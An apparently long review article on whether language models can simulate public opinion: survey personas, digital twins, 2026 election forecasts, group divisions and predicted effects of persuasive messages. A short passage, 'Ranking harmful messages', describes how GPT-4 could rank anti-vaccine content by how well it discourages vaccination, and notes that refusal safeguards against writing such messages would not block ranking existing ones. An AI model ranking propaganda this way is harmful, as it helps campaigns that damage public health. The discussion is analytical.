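*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tested nine models with personas, with examples in the prompt and with fine-tuning. It checked whether the simulated opinions about content moderation and fact-checking were logically consistent and whether they met the expectations of the people who would use them. No combination of model and method passed both checks.

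### Chile and Taiwan

Most of this research concerns Americans, who are unusually well documented in English-language text. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) tested 13 models against a Chilean survey of 1,482 people, interviewed face to face in August and September 2024. The models received descriptions of the respondents and predicted each person's view of the national economy. They included several versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, and open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Every model got between 44% and 55% of the answers right, and the newer and larger ones had no clear advantage. Adding people's political interest and ideology to the descriptions made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

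Four of the models then answered more questions. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick got the scores a program would get by giving everyone the majority answer. Each matched 94.0% of the respondents, and the three had identical scores on every other measure. Their average precision was 88.3%, which is 0.94 squared, apart from rounding. Precision is the share of a model's uses of an answer that were correct, and the average weights each answer by how common it was.

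To see why, imagine that 94 of 100 Chileans distrust parties and a program predicts distrust for all 100. Its predictions of distrust are right 94% of the time, and that answer has a weight of 94%. It never predicts trust, so that answer adds nothing, and the weighted average is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. The models had apparently captured Chileans' overwhelming distrust of parties, but not which Chileans were the exceptions. Predicting distrust for everyone overestimates the national figure by only 6 points, but on a question that split the country 55 to 45, predicting the majority answer for everyone would be off by 45 points.

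In a harder test in Taiwan, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models people's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and had them predict the same people's answers to 14 others. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did best, getting 52% right, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer. A conventional statistical method trained on about 960 other respondents got 58%, so Qwen3.5 closed roughly half the gap between the baseline and that method without any such training. Qwen3.5 also slightly outperformed an OpenAI model with more than four times as many parameters, perhaps because its training data included more Chinese text.

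The models did best on which party would most improve welfare, averaging 67%. They averaged only 23% on the central issue in Taiwanese politics, whether to move towards independence or unification with China, against 56% for the statistical method. A forecaster relying on them would have been badly misled on that issue. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge because the subject is sensitive. The prompts included the national distributions of answers, so the study is better evidence about predicting individuals than about estimating what a country thinks.

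### Answers that already exist

Some of the best scores on past surveys and elections may owe a lot to memorised results. Verasight cites a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues that used a language model to simulate the 2020 presidential election. The simulated state results had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the real ones, but the real ones had been widely reported online for years. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a problem for any backtest, a test on past events.

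A model could learn a survey's results without seeing the survey itself, for example from a news article reporting that most Americans support background checks for gun buyers. The survey that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data ran until October of that year. They thought it unlikely that the data included results for their particular groups, but they could not rule it out.

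Researchers can also introduce known answers into a model's results by trying different prompts and keeping the one that best matches a known result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) addresses this problem by rerunning the third study by Argyle and colleagues in many configurations on the same 500 respondents.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided both problems by registering their predictions before anyone answered the questions. They created a synthetic version of each of the 1,271 people in a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, using the person's background and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then predicted how these people would answer 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, and 1,161 residents later took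 the 2026 survey.

The predictions put the questions in roughly the right order, from lowest average answer to highest. The rank correlation, which compares positions instead of values, was 0.71. Two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 answers reached only about 0.2. When the researchers randomly split the human respondents into two halves, the two halves' rankings correlated at 0.98, so the language model could still improve a lot.

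Most of the predicted averages were close too. On a scale from 0 to 1, half were within about 0.06 of the real average. But the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when only 37.5% had. It also predicted that people walked a few times a week, when the average answer was closer to a few times a month.

This result is better than one would expect from Verasight's errors on unfamiliar questions, perhaps mainly because the Baltimore personas contained far more information about each person. The measure was also easier to do well on, because a prediction can get the average answer right while getting the share of people who chose each option wrong. As in earlier studies, the synthetic respondents' answers varied too little, and the model could not reliably predict which questions would produce the most disagreement. Fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the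 survey improved the model's ranking of questions by disagreement, raising the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.44, but did not improve its ranking by average answer.

### The 2026 midterms

Election forecasts can be checked against a public result that could not have been in the model's training data. For its November 2026 report, Verasight simulated 14 competitive US Senate races with GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model much newer than those used in most of the other studies. It drew 1,000 personas for each state from a population matched to the results of the 2024 election and to national figures for party identification. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

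| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error remaining without that lean | About 6 points | About 5 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the other two, because subtracting the square of the average lean from the squared error leaves the part that varied between states. Much of the polls' advantage came from their smaller lean. Matching the personas to the 2024 electorate may have contributed to their larger lean, because the country had since moved towards the Democrats. The synthetic respondents were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

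Verasight has a commercial interest in this result and has also advertised the accuracy of its own polls of people in the same elections. Still, the comparison does not strongly favor polls. The two methods differed by one winner, and 14 races that share a national swing provide less evidence than 14 independent ones. The report used preliminary returns from November 5, so the exact figures could change a little.

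The best human polls were much closer by the end of the campaign. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final surveys of five organisations in the six races rated as toss-ups. Their mean absolute errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. These figures use a different measure and cover fewer races, so they cannot be compared directly with Verasight's.

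Another synthetic poll erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People* (*PS: Political Science & Politics*, 2026), Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues gave personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then worked through the stages a person might go through to answer a survey. For one week of the U.S. House campaign, the method put the Democrats' national lead at 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers took the difference as a sign of leftward bias.

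The election made that estimate look better. Morris (2026) reported in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that the Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by about 14 points. The synthetic poll therefore overestimated their margin by about 5 points, and the polling average underestimated it by about the same amount. One national estimate isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck. But since one synthetic method leaned Republican and the other leaned Democratic, the direction of the bias seems to depend at least partly on how researchers build the personas.

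Companies that sell synthetic samples have offered less evidence of this kind. Before the vote, Semafor's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024) published a forecast from Aaru, which builds thousands of artificial voters from census and other demographic data. Aaru predicted Kamala Harris would win. Mendoza (2024), in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, reported that most of Aaru's predictions were wrong, though the company maintained its approach was still better than traditional polling. A close election is a weak test of any method. Vendors do not seem to have published comparable forecasts before the 2026 midterms.

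*AI polls are fake polls* objects to the whole comparison, arguing that polls are meant to collect new data and silicon sampling collects none. The criticism is fair for methods that rely on invented personas, which can reflect a change in opinion only if someone adds information about it.

A language model can also process new data from real people. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, sampled social media accounts that had recently posted about the main candidates before the 2020 election. They used a language model to infer each user's likely background and vote from the posts. This method could detect changes of mind after the model's training ended, at least among people who post about politics.

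## Can it find where a society is divided?

A model can match every national total and still miss a division between groups. Suppose 60% of people in cities and 40% of people in the countryside support a new railway, and the two groups are the same size. National support is 50%, just as it would be if support were 50% in both places. To find the division, a model has to get the direction and size of the gap right. It also has to show how much people disagree within each group, and whether the two groups differ on other issues too.

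One subtraction gives the direction and the size:

gap = share of group A in favour − share of group B in favour

With city residents as group A, the gap is +20 percentage points. A negative number would mean that the countryside was keener.

For a yes-or-no question, the variance p(1 − p) measures disagreement within a group, where p is the share in favour. It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the group splits evenly. In the railway example, each group has a variance of 0.24 and the whole population has 0.25. Eta-squared combines these figures into the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

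η² = 1 − (average variance within groups) / (variance in the whole population)

For the railway, this is 1 − 0.24/0.25, or 4%. Even with a 20-point gap, 96% of the variation is among people who live in the same kind of place.

Researchers can measure how closely opinions on different issues are related by calculating the correlation between people's answers. For two policies, the correlation is 1 if exactly the same people support both, and 0 if the two opinions are unrelated.

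### Exaggerated gaps

In 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built digital twins of members of its own survey panel. According to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), Pew gave a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers and had it complete new questionnaires as that person. Pew then compared the twins' answers with the real panel's by race, age and party.

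Pew published the results in September as *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). The twins estimated national opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The personas in some earlier studies may have agreed because they shared the same brief description. That explanation is less likely here because Pew's twins were given real people's earlier answers.

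When a model makes larger errors for one group, it can misjudge the gap between two groups, even if its answers for the other group are perfect. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy. If a model estimates Democratic support correctly but puts Republican support at 25%, its estimate of the gap is 45 points instead of 25.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured the exaggeration question by question. They gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Meta's Llama the demographic profiles of people who had answered the General Social Survey (a long-running US study) or the World Values Survey (which covered 63 countries).

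Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among the synthetic respondents. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and as much as 67% among the synthetic respondents. Real Americans were barely divided along political lines over banks, as the share with a great deal of confidence in them ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Anyone relying on the simulation would have concluded that they were sharply divided.

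When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap between the most and least favourable groups was 2.3 times its real size in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. The model also misidentified the most favourable group in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

Part of this may be a statistical artefact. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys but used only about 100 synthetic respondents per question, and small groups differ by chance. Even if answers had nothing to do with politics, seven political categories would explain about 6% of the variation in a sample of 100, on average ((7 − 1)/(100 − 1)). The typical excess in the US survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so chance could account for a good share of it, but not for a jump from 1.5% to 67%.

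### Compressed gaps

Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem. They tested 11 open models on two surveys of Americans, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. Each model received eight of a person's earlier answers and 15 demographic details, then assigned a probability to each possible answer to a new question. The researchers checked about 2,500 group differences that were statistically clear and at least 5 points wide among the real respondents.

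The typical model missed 55% of these differences, and the median gap was about a fifth of its real size. When a model showed a clear gap, it correctly identified the more favourable group about eight times out of nine.

Some of the errors would have nearly hidden a division or reversed it. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

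The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on their attitudes. The typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes. A conventional statistical model with the same information about each person reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes, but it was trained on other respondents' answers to the same question, which nobody has when a question is new. Still, its results show that the prompts contained enough information to recover most of the differences in attitudes.

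To find out where the models' group differences came from, Wang and colleagues also shuffled the demographic profiles, so a model might receive one person's earlier answers with another person's age, income and religion. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments outside a retirement account. The gap in the models' predictions was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by each person's actual income.

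The models' gap came almost entirely from the label. Companies and researchers often validate synthetic respondents by checking that they reproduce well-known differences between groups. A model can pass that check by repeating what people generally associate with the rich or the religious, even if it has learned nothing from the individuals it is supposed to represent.

### How both errors can happen

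If a model gives each group's commonest answer, it exaggerates the railway division. If it spreads its probabilities too evenly, it compresses it.

| | Support in cities | Support in countryside | Gap | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 4% |
| Commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |
| Hedged probabilities | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 0.2% |

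If a model always gives each group's most common answer, it can make a small gap between groups look like a deep division, but it can also hide a real gap. For example, if support were 75% in the cities and 55% in the countryside, the model's answers would show 100% support in both, and the 20-point gap would disappear.

There is a possible reason for the habit in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025). Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and a model answers "support" with probability q. The chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is

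0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. Always answering "support" matches 60% of people, while answering "support" 60% of the time matches only 52%. A model trained to match as many people as possible would therefore drop the minority view entirely.

Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and whether it holds depends on what the training rewards. Developers first train a language model on ordinary text, penalising it according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions, so this stage doesn't reward dropping the minority view. The argument fits the later training better, when developers turn the model into a chatbot by rewarding answers that people prefer.

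When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants from a 2020 US election survey, the models severely underrepresented minority opinions within the groups they simulated. The hypothesis predicts this result, but so do other explanations, including training text in which some people's views are scarce.

The other evidence only partly supports the explanation. Pew's twins showed large gaps and near-unanimity, the two effects expected from giving the most common answer. Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of collecting single answers and found compressed gaps. But hedging can only shrink a gap, so it can't explain why atheists and Catholics swapped places.

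Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by asking each model for a single answer in one prompt and for the probability of every answer in another. If the exaggeration came only from choosing the most common answer, it should mostly have disappeared when the models gave probabilities. On the international questions, the larger Llama model typically overstated the share of variation explained by group by about 14 percentage points with single answers and 5 with probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overstatement hardly changed on those questions, and on the US questions it rose from 8 points to 10. Its stated probabilities differed too much between groups, which looks more like stereotyping than an effect of choosing the most common answer.

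The two studies also counted different gaps. Chen and colleagues included questions on which real groups barely differed, while Wang and colleagues counted only differences of 5 points or more. A model that reported a 10-point gap on every question would overstate the 3-point gaps and understate the 30-point ones, so it would seem to exaggerate differences in Chen and colleagues' study and to understate them in Wang and colleagues'.

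The topic also seems to matter. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, but exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race.

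The models' answers for each group were also less accurate overall than using the survey's average answer for every group. Using the average shows no divisions between groups, so the divisions the models predicted between these groups made the estimates less accurate overall.

### Party labels and rare groups

In the United States, models may rely more on a person's party than on any other label. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compares 18 models, from tiny ones to large commercial systems, with a national survey on policy issues. The larger commercial models were generally more accurate. But the models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

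This could make a society's issues seem to line up more than they do. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support stricter gun laws. The same percentages support increasing immigration, and within each party the two opinions are unrelated. Nationally, the correlation between the opinions is then 0.36, and 32% of people support one policy but not the other. A model that gave everyone their party's most common answer would raise the correlation to 1, and a mediator relying on the model would miss the people who agree with each party's majority on one issue.

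Party is also a poor guide to people who are unusual for their party. Shor and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Stereotypes based on race and on party would often give opposite answers for such people, and there is less text by or about them to show which answer is right.

Errors of this kind are easy to overlook, because a small group has little effect on the total for all Republicans or all Black Americans. Errors can also cancel out, so a model can be exactly right about men as a whole and still miss a division between young men and old men. Such a model lacks what Li and colleagues call structural consistency, which means that estimates stay accurate however finely a researcher divides the population. They found serious failures of structural consistency in the GPT-4 and Llama answers.

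Adding more details to a persona doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Using personas with several attributes didn't clearly improve accuracy overall, and in many cases significantly reduced it. Results for most questions hardly changed, and most of the distortion was in a few questions and among underrepresented groups. Ratto likewise found lower accuracy for ethnic and racial minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

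On this evidence, synthetic respondents are least suitable for the groups that pollsters struggle to reach, although their promoters often suggest using them for those groups. The digital twins of Morris and colleagues also failed systematically within individual groups, even though their national figures were close on a few prominent political questions.

Changing the order of information in a prompt can change the results even when the content stays the same. Shor and colleagues gave models the same facts about the same people in a different order, and some estimates of national opinion moved by 10 points or more. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers changed about 10% of the Claude models' predictions on the US questions, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran the same prompt again. Many real gaps between groups are smaller than 10 points, so a researcher who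 tried only one version of a prompt could mistake the prompt's effect for a feature of the society.

### Copies of real people

A digital twin might avoid stereotypes if it had enough information about the person it imitates. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 individual Americans' answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They published their plans in advance, then compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 studies. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so the model could not have memorised their results.

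The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, where 100% means an exact match and 0% means being off by the full length of the scale. But random answers scored 63%, and personas with only 14 demographic details did about as well as the twins. In an earlier study, the participants themselves scored about 82% when they answered the same questions twice.

The extra information helped more with telling people apart. Across participants, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.20, higher than with demographic personas. At that level, one set of answers accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other (the square of 0.20). But the twins needed no participants' answers from each new study, while a conventional machine-learning method would have needed about 180 participants' answers to do as well.

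For finding where a society is divided, the distribution of the twins' errors is more worrying than their average size. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins did worse on politics than on personality or social behaviour. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. They were also more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those further from the centre.

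The twins' average answers were off by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues point out that this is roughly the error to expect from asking ten people.

Park and colleagues (2024) had reported a more encouraging result with agents based on interviews. They interviewed more than 1,000 people, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer the General Social Survey as each person. Peng and colleagues report that the agents scored 85%, measured against how consistently participants repeated their own answers. If people repeated their answers 80% of the time and their agents matched them 68% of the time, the score would be 68/80, or 85%.

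By the same kind of calculation, Peng and colleagues' twins would score about 92%, but random answers would score 77%. The 85% for Park and colleagues' agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a simpler method would have scored on the same questions. The two studies used different questions and scoring methods, so this comparison doesn't show that Park and colleagues' agents were close to guessing.

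Park and colleagues also reported a correlation above 0.20, but they calculated it across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that measure without telling people apart. The General Social Survey is old and famous enough that its results may have been in the training data. Interviews might still contain something that 500 fixed questions miss, such as the reasons people give for their views. A fair test would build both kinds of twin for the same people and test them on the same new questions.

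### Looking for unknown divisions

Cerina and Duch had a language model classify real social media posts from before the 2020 US presidential election, rather than invent respondents. The model's labels for users' characteristics tended to agree with human raters' labels. The researchers then used multilevel regression and poststratification, a standard method for estimating opinion in small groups. The regression estimates how each type of person in each state will vote, using data from similar types where there are few users. Poststratification then weights these estimates by how common each type is in the state, as Simulmatics did.

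People who post about candidates are a very unrepresentative sample, so Cerina and Duch also added a correction for the remaining bias. Their state estimates were about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight. This is stronger evidence about a real division than most persona studies offer, because the differences between states came from current human behaviour rather than from a model's associations with Texas or Vermont. But the method was tested on a past election and on the best-documented political division in the country. We can't tell from the results whether it would work for an issue on which few people post, or in a country where posting about politics is dangerous.

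None of these studies shows a model finding a division that surveys had missed. Most could not have shown this, because they scored the models against differences that surveys had already measured. Cerina and Duch's method could in principle pick up a new dispute as people begin to argue about it, but they used it to estimate votes for two known candidates. The Baltimore study by Bafna and colleagues came closer to a test, because the researchers registered their predictions before the survey began. The model was weak at predicting which questions would produce the most disagreement, which is easier than predicting which groups will be on each side.

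In a convincing test, a model would predict the gaps between groups on questions that nobody has asked, and researchers would then put those questions to real people and count false alarms as well as successes. On the international questions in Chen and colleagues' study, in 28% of the comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers showed a gap of at least 25 points while real people showed a gap of no more than 10. Since not every comparison produced a large gap, more than 28% of the model's large gaps may have been false. The share of comparisons with this mismatch reached 41% for two of the other models. Anyone using a model's predictions, whether a mediator or a campaign looking for a division to exploit, would still need a survey to tell which divisions are real.

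## Can it predict which messages will change minds?

A survey can check a claimed division because the division already exists, but testing a prediction about a message's effect takes an experiment, since people have to see the message first. Social scientists have run many such experiments, so researchers can compare a language model's predictions with known results.

### Seventy experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) is at the centre of this debate. It collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked.

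The researchers had GPT-4 stand in for the participants, reading each condition's text and answering as a varied set of Americans. They used the differences between the conditions' average answers as the predicted treatment effects, then compared these with the measured effects.

The two were strongly correlated. Across the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had specifically set out to test, the correlation was 0.81, according to a reanalysis by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*

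Memorized results don't seem to explain the correlation, which stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. Predictions from several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also correlated strongly with the actual results.

Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people who forecast the same results. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts, a demanding standard because pooling cancels out some individual mistakes. Bickley points out that combining the model's predictions with the human ones worked better than using either alone. So people and GPT-4 must have made partly different mistakes, unlike the two language models that Verasight averaged.

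### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A model that doubled every effect would rank the messages perfectly, but its errors would be exactly as large as if it had predicted no effect for any message.

Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with this forecast of zero. They counted a prediction as a match if it was statistically equivalent to the human result within 0.2 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that margin is 10 percentage points. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 results, while predicting zero every time would have matched 72.

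GPT-4 showed some skill beyond that of always predicting zero. It matched 16 results that predicting zero missed, while a model with the same amount of random noise but no response to the messages would have matched only one or two such results. The other 42 of GPT-4's 58 matches are poor evidence of skill, since predicting zero matched them too.

Shrinking the predictions removes much of the problem. Shao and colleagues estimated how much to shrink the predictions for each experiment by using the other experiments in the archive. This correction took GPT-4's average squared error from 10% to 66% below that of always predicting zero. A user with a good collection of past experiments could therefore get useful estimates of effect size from GPT-4, at least for messages similar to those in the collection. For a new kind of message, nobody would know how much to shrink the prediction.

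### Choosing between similar messages

A campaign usually has to choose among several messages that might achieve the same goal. The closest test of that choice is a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with these effects than with those in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

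*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the project's 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation between predicted and measured effects of 0.47 for megastudies conducted as surveys and 0.27 for those conducted in the field, where researchers observe people in ordinary life. Squared, these correlations mean that the predictions accounted for about 22% of the variation in the survey effects and 7% in the field effects.

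Part of the drop probably occurs because predicting results within a megastudy is harder. In a mixed archive, a forecaster can do well by knowing that people change their minds more easily about an obscure regulation than about abortion. In a megastudy, every message addresses the same subject, so that knowledge doesn't help. The real differences between messages are also smaller, so chance errors in the human results obscure more of them. If the true effects vary as much as the chance errors do, even a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured results.

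Still, the experts faced the same difficulties and did no better. A campaign that already relies on experts could get roughly the same help from GPT-4 for much less money, although 0.81 is the wrong figure to quote for that use. How much the campaign would gain from picking a better message is a separate question.

### When a message affects everyone alike

GPT-4 predicted effects fairly well within demographic groups, although Bickley notes somewhat higher accuracy for white and Republican samples. Pew's digital twins, by contrast, were especially inaccurate about Republicans' opinions.

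A model can predict messages' effects well within every group without capturing any of the differences between groups, so accurate predictions within groups don't show that GPT-4 can predict which messages work on which people. In this invented example, the model gives men and women the same prediction for each of three messages.

| Effect on support, in points | Message A | Message B | Message C |
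|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect on men | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Real effect on women | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Model's prediction for both | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The model's predictions correlate at 0.99 with the real effects on men and at 0.96 with those on women. But the model predicts that each message will have the same effect on both sexes, although messages A and B work better on women and message C works better on men. Both correlations are high because the effects vary far more between messages than between men and women.

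Real experiments often find similar effects in different groups. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, cite earlier research in which cheap online samples, whose members differ from the general public in many ways, often produced treatment effects similar to those in representative samples. They also cite four well-known foreign-policy experiments whose effects had the same direction across a varied set of countries. If a message moves most groups by a similar amount, one good estimate of its effect can be used for all of them.

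It is harder to predict how much a message's effect differs between two groups, and GPT-4 did this poorly, according to the 2024 working paper. In a related study, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another.

On this evidence, GPT-4 is more useful for choosing one message for a whole country than for choosing a different message for each group. It would also be poor at identifying messages that push groups further apart, because it predicts much the same effect for every group.

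### Ranking harmful messages

Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined how someone might misuse these predictions. They found that GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley explains that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still be able to pick out the most damaging ones from an existing set.

The internet already contains plenty of anti-vaccine messages, so a propagandist may need less help writing them than identifying which ones work. Safeguards that only stop a model from writing such messages would not stop it from ranking existing ones. Requests for such a ranking would also be hard to block, since a health agency's request might look much the same.

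The test concerned people's stated intentions, and someone who intends to skip a vaccine may still get it. The low correlation for field megastudies suggests that a ranking by effect on real vaccinations would be considerably less accurate.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Companies that sell synthetic respondents often support their claims by showing that the simulated answers resemble real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this resemblance is nearly worthless as evidence that synthetic respondents can predict a message's effect.

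| Average support, out of 100 | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Model X | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| Model Y | 51 | 51 | 0 |

Model Y's answers are much closer to the real ones in both conditions, but it misses the effect entirely. Model X's answers are 10 points too high in both conditions, so subtracting one from the other still gives the correct effect.

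To find out how common this is, Li and Ji used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant saw either no intervention or one of 11, such as a statement of the scientific consensus or an invitation to write a letter to future generations. Three small, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received each participant's profile and predicted three outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees the person would earn by doing a tedious task.

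The language models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as two conventional statistical models trained on real answers. The language models missed by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, and the statistical models by 23 to 24. But the language models were worse at predicting the treatment effects, missing by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the statistical models.

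When Li and Ji gave the language models real answers from similar participants as examples, the predicted answers became more realistic, but the errors in the predicted treatment effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Anthropic's model, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from about 8 points to 44. Having the models first reason about each person's values and sense of obligation reduced the effect errors in eight of nine combinations, but didn't reliably make the answers more realistic. A developer who could check the predictions only against survey answers would probably have chosen the first method, even though it usually made the predicted effects less accurate.

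Tree planting was the hardest outcome to predict. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with the number of trees planted. Among participants simulated by OpenAI's model, the correlation was 0.39, so the model overstated how closely behaviour follows belief. Li and Ji also rewrote some interventions to argue for the opposite conclusion. The predicted effects on belief and policy support fell, as they should have, but the predicted effects on tree planting changed in no consistent direction. The models had apparently learned how people talk about the climate and predicted their behaviour from that.

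Two further experiments, with 20,785 participants in all, also showed no consistent relationship between realistic answers and accurate effects.

These results conflict with the *Nature* study less directly than they seem to. Ashokkumar and colleagues mainly tested whether larger predicted effects went with larger real ones. Li and Ji measured how many points each prediction missed by, so exaggerated predictions counted as errors. They also calculated effects separately for each country, which leaves only about 80 people per condition in an average country. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would shift a measured effect by about 3 points on average, so even perfect predictions would appear to contain errors. The same noise affected the conventional models, though, and their errors were still half as large.

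Li and Ji used lightweight models and did not train them further, so their 9-point error is weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do. Their argument against realism as a test does not depend on the choice of model, because the subtraction in the example above works the same way however good the model is.

### Knowing an effect and acting it out

A language model can predict an experiment's result by simulating the participants, as GPT-4 did for the *Nature* study, or by forecasting the result directly. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using REFLEX, a set of 30 simulated experiments based on classic studies of human behaviour. Each experiment changed one social factor, such as a penalty or the information available to participants, and kept everything else the same.

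The best model scored 0.847 when it judged the direction of the effect directly. When models acted as the participants and the researchers inferred the effect from the models' behavior, the best score was 0.453. Scores also tended to be lower for experiments with more steps between the change and the final outcome.

Zheng and colleagues use an imaginary case to show how a simulation can get people's beliefs right but their behavior wrong. Suppose a policy raises the share of people who believe cooperation is worthwhile from 25% to 75%. Real people cooperate if they believe this and don't otherwise, so cooperation also rises by 50 percentage points. A simulated population might hold the same beliefs, but if it consists of chatbots trained to be helpful, they may all cooperate regardless. Cooperation is then 100% both before and after the policy, so the policy has no effect in the simulation.

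Their second case involves two people who try to make the same choice. Seeing each other's choices helps humans coordinate because they copy each other, but simulated people choose the opposite option, which makes coordination impossible. Each simulated person still picks each option half the time, as each human does, so checking individuals separately would not reveal the problem.

The gap in scores may overstate how well the models understand people. The experiments are classics, so a model can judge the direction of a result from memory, which helps less when it has to act out the experiment. REFLEX is therefore good evidence that the simulations were poor, but weaker evidence that the direct judgments would be as good for new experiments.

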